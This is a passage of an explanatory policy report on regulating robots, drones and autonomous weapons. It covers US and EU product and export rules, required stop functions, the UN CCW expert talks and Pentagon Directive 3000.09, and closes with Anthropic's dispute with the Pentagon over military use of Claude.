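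For ordinary security flaws, testing each model would probably work better than banning models by country of origin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 of 80 foreign models and 4 of 20 American models have a serious flaw. Banning all the foreign models would remove 24 of the 28 flawed models, but also 56 sound ones. If all 100 models were instead put through a test that catches three quarters of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects one in twelve sound ones, 21 flawed models and only 6 sound ones would be removed. Testing would also catch flawed American models, which the ban would not cover.

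The best reply is that a hostile maker could send a machine different software after it has been tested. This is a strong argument for excluding suspect suppliers from power stations and army bases, but a much weaker one for excluding their lawnmowers from suburban gardens.

The FCC allows software updates to approved robots until 1 January 2029, because blocking updates would leave those robots with known security holes. Han Kun says it is unclear whether the FCC will extend this permission. If it doesn't, the ban could eventually make the robots already in American homes less secure.

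Companies can also easily lie about where a machine comes from. On 21 July the FCC began proceedings to revoke its authorisation of a drone from Odyssey Robot, a company registered in Delaware. Odyssey had said that it developed the drone in California and that a Texas company assembled it. According to Han Kun, the Texas company denied any business relationship with Odyssey, and the test reports showed that the drone was tested in China. A security researcher had raised the alarm, which suggests that paperwork checks alone would not have been enough.

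### Exporting, flying and driving

Exporting countries worry that foreigners will use their robots for war. From 29 December, China will decide which of its best legged robots may be exported, while the United States refuses many of the new ones. More than 40 countries, including the United States, coordinate their controls on dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its list covers drones that can fly beyond the pilot's sight for at least an hour, and some that fly for only half an hour but can handle strong gusts.

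A licence can also depend on how the buyer plans to use the machine. Since September 2024, China has prohibited exports of even those civilian drones not otherwise subject to export controls if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for military purposes or terrorism. This targets misuse more directly than limits on weight or speed, but a buyer can lie, and dealers in a third country can resell the drones.

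Flying rules restrict the user rather than the product. In the European Union's lowest-risk category, which needs no individual permission, drones may not carry dangerous goods or drop anything. An attacker will ignore that rule, but it gives police a reason to intervene when they see a drone dropping packages over a crowd. Remote ID can help them find the pilot.

Driverless cars need more direct permission. California requires companies to have permits to test and operate them on public roads. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a woman about six metres. Another car had knocked her into its path. Because Cruise needed the permits, the state could take its whole driverless fleet off the road. No comparable permit exists for household robots, so a regulator that loses confidence in one has to rely on a product recall.

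### Duties to build in a stop

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to pass a resolution asking the European Commission to propose rules on robots. A model licence attached to the resolution called for designers to include kill switches, Tweakers reported, but didn't explain how the switches should work. The Commission could reject the request if it gave reasons.

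The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, made part of that idea binding. People overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for humanoids because they need power to stand and can fall if it is cut.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as in policing or hiring. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It can therefore cover a robot dog at a chemical plant but not an identical one at an army base.

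The EU's Machinery Regulation will affect many robots sooner, because it applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely or send them to a safe position. Makers must also design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and protect critical software against tampering. An outside body must assess safety components that keep changing their behaviour through machine learning.

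The security duties address takeovers more directly than the AI Act's stop button does. But the regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for the military or police, and other laws cover aircraft and most road vehicles.

China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids on 2 December 2026. Every robot would need a unique identity number protected against tampering, according to 24 Chasa. After an attack, police could use that number to trace a damaged humanoid to its seller and perhaps its owner. It wouldn't help much if the owner had bought the robot second-hand for cash and the seller hadn't recorded the sale.

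The draft also includes what HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* calls a "one-click kill switch", but the switch would turn off only the robot's emotional interaction. The robot could still walk, lift and hit things. The draft mainly concerns privacy, emotional dependence and consent to intimate contact. Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, three large Chinese makers, helped to write it. They know what is technically possible, but they have an interest in rules that are cheap to follow. The standard would apply only to humanoids, so it would not cover robot dogs.

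### What reaches a determined attacker

Someone willing to commit murder won't obey a ban on arming robots, but the ban may still help police stop him if he has to build and test his machine before using it. Suppose police find 10 out of 100 such people in time. If they have to prove a planned attack and can do so in only half of those cases, they stop five. If possessing an armed robot is itself a crime, they might stop nine. Only better intelligence or physical defences would help against the other 90.

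Import bans and product rules affect this attacker only if he needs a product from a lawful company. He can use an older robot or build a drone from parts. Controls on explosives may do more to stop him, because they apply no matter which machine he uses. Export controls may only slow a determined government, as they slowed Ukraine's supply of drone parts.

An intruder who wants to take over someone else's robots needs a weakness in a product that a lawful company made. A law that requires the company to secure its software makes the attack harder, even if the intruder ignores the law. Few other duties on lawful companies directly hinder criminals.

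Supporters of the Massachusetts bill also defend the parts that mostly affect people who obey the law. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, formerly of DJI, calls the bill a "common sense framework", according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill moves to pull the plug on armed robots* (2026). AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told the ACLU of Massachusetts that the bill would promote public safety and public acceptance of robots. According to The Robot Report, one supporter hopes other states will copy it.

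The companies have a commercial interest in this. If a flamethrower on a robot dog puts customers off all robot dogs, Boston Dynamics loses sales even though it sold neither the robot nor the flamethrower. The pledge couldn't stop competitors who refused to sign it, but a law would apply to them. The public also benefits if armed robots are not an ordinary product, so the companies' self-interest doesn't count against the bill. Mondaq notes that people in the United States already sell robots with flamethrowers. With every such sale, a thief, an angry relative or a curious teenager who lacks the skill or patience to build a weapon like this could get hold of one.

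Honest users would lose little, since few civilian jobs need an armed robot and the attorney general could grant waivers for some of those jobs. The FCC's ban is harder to justify as protection against violence. It denies Americans many useful machines, including some from friendly countries, while a domestic robot with poor security can stay on sale.

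## What rules bind armed forces?

The Massachusetts bill, the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation all make exceptions for armies. In war, soldiers must follow international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit how anyone may fight. Supporters and opponents of a new treaty among states accept that this law already covers autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough for a weapon that nobody can call back.

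### Duties written for people

Three duties apply to every attack. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

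Suppose a crew launches a drone to find and destroy an ammunition lorry, and the drone has no radio link. At launch the lorry is on an empty road and the attack is lawful. Twenty minutes later the lorry is parked beside a bus queue. The drone may still recognise it correctly, but the proportionality judgement is out of date, and nobody who notices the queue can cancel the attack. If the driver gets out with his hands up, the drone would also need to recognise that he is surrendering.

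Armies can't recall many ordinary weapons either. An artillery shell is beyond anyone's control once it leaves the gun, and that doesn't make artillery illegal. But the shell lands within a minute or two at a place the crew chose, whereas a searching drone may spend an hour over villages the crew has never looked at. If civilians turn up at a steady rate, the expected number of encounters is

encounters = rate × area searched × time

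If one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every two hours, a drone that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes would meet a vehicle on about one flight in twelve. A drone that searches ten square kilometres for an hour would meet five on average. Tight limits on time and area can therefore partly make up for losing the ability to recall a weapon, but civilians could still gather in the first minute of a search, for example to queue for a bus.

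Before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Türkiye never joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state judges its own weapons, and few publish the results.

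Software makes these legal reviews harder. Lawyers can examine a new artillery shell once, but recognition software needs frequent retraining. If an army updates a drone's software weekly and a review takes three months, by the end of the review soldiers will be using a version about thirteen updates newer than the one the lawyers examined. If nobody can recall the drone after launch, the review is also one of the last chances to catch a fault.

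### What the experts agreed in September

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the CCW, the 1980 weapons convention, where any of the 128 member states can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to work on "elements" that could go into either a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported that it adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. He was speaking at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

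GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, sets out the practical limits in detail. The experts changed some of the wording before adopting the elements, so the draft is a better guide to their approach than to the exact terms. It provides that states should restrict a weapon's types of target, duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. A drone permitted to search five square kilometres for 20 minutes and attack one armoured vehicle would easily fit these limits, but one that patrols a province until it finds a target would be much harder to justify.

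The draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It does call for human intervention before a weapon significantly changes its mission, including through learning in flight. For example, a drone sent to attack tanks shouldn't add lorries to its target list without human intervention.

The draft says states should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" weakens this measure, because an army could satisfy it with a timer and no radio link, much as the mines protocol relies on self-destruction. A timer limits how long a drone stays dangerous after a mistake, but it can't save the people in the bus queue. The draft's measures are also only recommendations. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member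 of the American delegation, reports that the group had already reached consensus on several of them, including self-destruct mechanisms and limits on targets, as non-binding measures.

Deciding which weapons the elements cover was harder. On the last day, In den Bosch explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers built it for. A drone with both piloted and autonomous modes would therefore be covered. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

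In den Bosch also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that soldiers have identified, from a category of targets within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a category can still meet the definition. On that reading, a drone looking for any tank meets it, while terminal guidance onto a tank that a pilot has selected probably doesn't. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would probably meet it too, if its operators really left it to choose among propane tanks. This is the chair's interpretation, and governments may read the text differently.

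The experts also dropped a paragraph that told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. This paragraph dealt more directly with supply than any other part of the text. In den Bosch explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Human Rights Watch calls the final report "significantly watered down" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but accepts that it left room for stronger action in November.

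Governments interpret even the agreed duties differently. Türkiye, whose state-linked industry builds the Kargu-2, joined the consensus but stated for the record that the text created no new obligations. It added that each state would conduct legal reviews only as far as its existing obligations required, and that references to human control didn't mean constant direct control.

### Two more years

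The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and in 2028 they will recommend what legal form it should take, according to Anews. It could become a binding protocol to the convention or a declaration that no state has to follow. Disputes over procedure also prevented the conference from formally reviewing how states apply the existing rules.

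Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed chance to begin negotiating immediately. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that the mandate had been watered down, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year, WFTV reported.

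Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, which covered only elements. But the opponents can block a treaty in 2028 as they blocked negotiations in 2026. Two more years of work could produce clearer rules without making those governments more willing to be bound by them.

Support is much wider outside Geneva. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The call was stronger than in 2025, when the UN General Assembly asked states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions are not binding. More states voted for this one than the hundred or so that want a treaty, probably because "instrument"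 can mean something less than a treaty.

Supporters may be able to start negotiations without every member's agreement. According to Just Security, the convention's Article 8(2) requires a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the members, and at least 18, agree to hold one. The convention has 128 members, so a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the experts' text by August, although being ready to negotiate isn't quite the same as asking for a conference. Because members customarily decide by consensus, one opponent could also block the protocol at the end.

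States could instead negotiate in a forum where no country has a veto, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not take part. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and several European states bordering Russia decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban. Just Security also warns that separate rules could make it harder for NATO members to fight together.

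### What Russia, China and Austria want

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or bans on autonomous weapons. It accepts that humanitarian law applies and that humans should control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of control. It also argues that the weapons could reduce harm in war. Letting each state decide what counts as control would allow almost anything, including drones like the V2U that operators may have no way to contact.

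China sounds more favourable to new rules. It told the same meeting that it supports developing rules for new technology within the convention, through a mandate that everyone can accept. But such rules might cover little. A Chinese working paper from 2022 describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their functions beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, and if all five are required, adding an off switch would be enough to make a weapon acceptable.

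Austria wants a treaty and thinks time is short. It told the meeting that humans must always remain in control, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim wouldn't settle the remaining disputes. It also complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes to the experts' text, some of them fundamental. Whether the November mandate meets Austria's standard depends on how states interpret "elaborate".

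Just Security reports that the United States objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it means different things to different states. The objection is fair, but the American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is at least as open to interpretation.

### The Pentagon's own directive

That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. The steps below come from the January 2023 version. They don't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although people often assume they do.

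Suppose the army wants a drone that searches for enemy air-defence vehicles and attacks them without asking.

1. **Human judgement.** The designers have to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A commander might do this by choosing the area, the type of vehicle and the time, without seeing the particular vehicle the drone will hit.
2. **Testing.** The army has to check the hardware and software and test the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators also need training and controls they can readily understand, with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system.
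3. **Ending an engagement.** The drone must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before it continues. A drone without a radio link can only break off.
4. **Senior review.** Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project before formal development begins. A similar group must approve it again before soldiers receive the drone. Lawyers review it as well.

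Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised defences that protect a base or ship from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, when commanders will most want to skip it.

The directive specifies more concretely than the experts' text who must approve a weapon and what the weapon must do when a mission goes wrong. But it is an internal policy, so a later defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country. Congress was considering its own rules in the defence bill for 2027. According to Just Security, one provision would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force.

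### Should states ban them?

Few people who call for a ban want to outlaw every weapon that can fire by itself. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and to allow others only against objects that are military by nature. A tank always qualifies, whereas a house becomes a military object only when it is used as one, for example by a sniper, and that is far harder for a machine to judge. The ICRC and the campaigners would also ban weapons whose effects people can't predict or control. Opponents' objection that a ban would outlaw missile defences therefore mostly doesn't apply to these proposals.

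Accountability is the most practical argument for a ban. If a drone picks the wrong person, the programmer didn't choose the victim, and the commander may honestly have expected a different target. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so possibly nobody has committed one. The best reply is that a commander is responsible for launching a weapon he can't control, just as he would be for shelling a town he hadn't looked at. The experts' draft takes this view and rejects any transfer of responsibility to machines. This reply works well for a reckless launch, but less well when the launch was careful and the software made a mistake nobody could have expected. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which no one goes to prison. The accountability argument strongly supports naming a responsible person and setting limits for each mission, but it doesn't by itself show that all autonomous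 attacks should be illegal.

According to the argument from dignity, a machine that kills a man because he matches a pattern hasn't understood that he is a person, however accurate the machine is. Sceptics answer that a gun crew shelling a trench doesn't consider each man in it either. Supporters can reply that the crew could still have refused to fire. Lower casualty figures won't persuade people who find a machine's decision to kill degrading in itself, and people who care only about casualties won't see why it matters that a machine made the decision. The argument applies only to weapons aimed at people, so it doesn't cover systems that shoot down missiles.

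Supporters also fear that these weapons will spread. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. A treaty won't stop someone from building a crude drone from parts, as Scharre argued about *Slaughterbots*. But it could reduce what armed groups and criminals can steal or buy from armies if it covers manufacture and transfer. The experts deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, and Armenia complained that the revised text left out the risk of weapons reaching the wrong hands.

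Opponents of a ban often argue that autonomous weapons could be more precise than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. That may prove true for some tasks, but an army with cheaper and better weapons may also attack more often. If, to use invented figures, piloted drones wrongly hit civilians in 4% of strikes and autonomous ones in 2%, switching to autonomous drones would cut the mistakes in 100 strikes from four to two. But if autonomy let the army carry out 300 strikes, it would make six mistakes. No published comparison from the war in Ukraine provides real figures.

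Speed is a convincing reason to let defences fire without a person approving each shot. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, and a person can't approve separate shots at twenty missiles in that time. The argument is weak for a drone that hunts for soldiers over several hours, because there may be plenty of time to ask a person for approval. The Red Cross proposal could allow a missile defence, because an incoming missile is military by nature.

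Verification is a more serious problem. A piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so an inspector who approves a drone can't know what an army will install on it later. Honest states might then give up an advantage while others cheat. Supporters can answer that most rules of war don't involve inspecting armies in advance, and that investigators collect evidence afterwards, as they did from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. A duty to keep readable records would make that easier, although an army that has broken the rules has a strong motive to get rid of them.

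The ICRC (2026) points to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before such weapons were widespread. The precedent is encouraging, but armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine both want more autonomy in their weapons. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would require both countries to give up less than a general ban would, and it would address the strongest objections to autonomous killing. Getting either army to accept it in the middle of a war would still be difficult.

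### Anthropic's refusal

Private companies make the most capable AI models, so a supplier might try to impose a limit that governments haven't agreed on. In early 2026, Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. Officials said they had no plans for the uses Anthropic objected to, but that a company shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate.

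Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the demand on 26 February. He wrote that today's most advanced AI wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors.

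Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its views. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were provisional, and no court had yet made a final decision on whether the government could punish a supplier in this way.

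Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. The contract language OpenAI published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on rules such as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to use in a drone that has lost its connection.

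A supplier can therefore keep its own model out of a weapon, with serious consequences for itself, but it can't stop others from building the weapon. If four companies each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Armies may not need any of these companies' models for small drones, which can run on much simpler ones.
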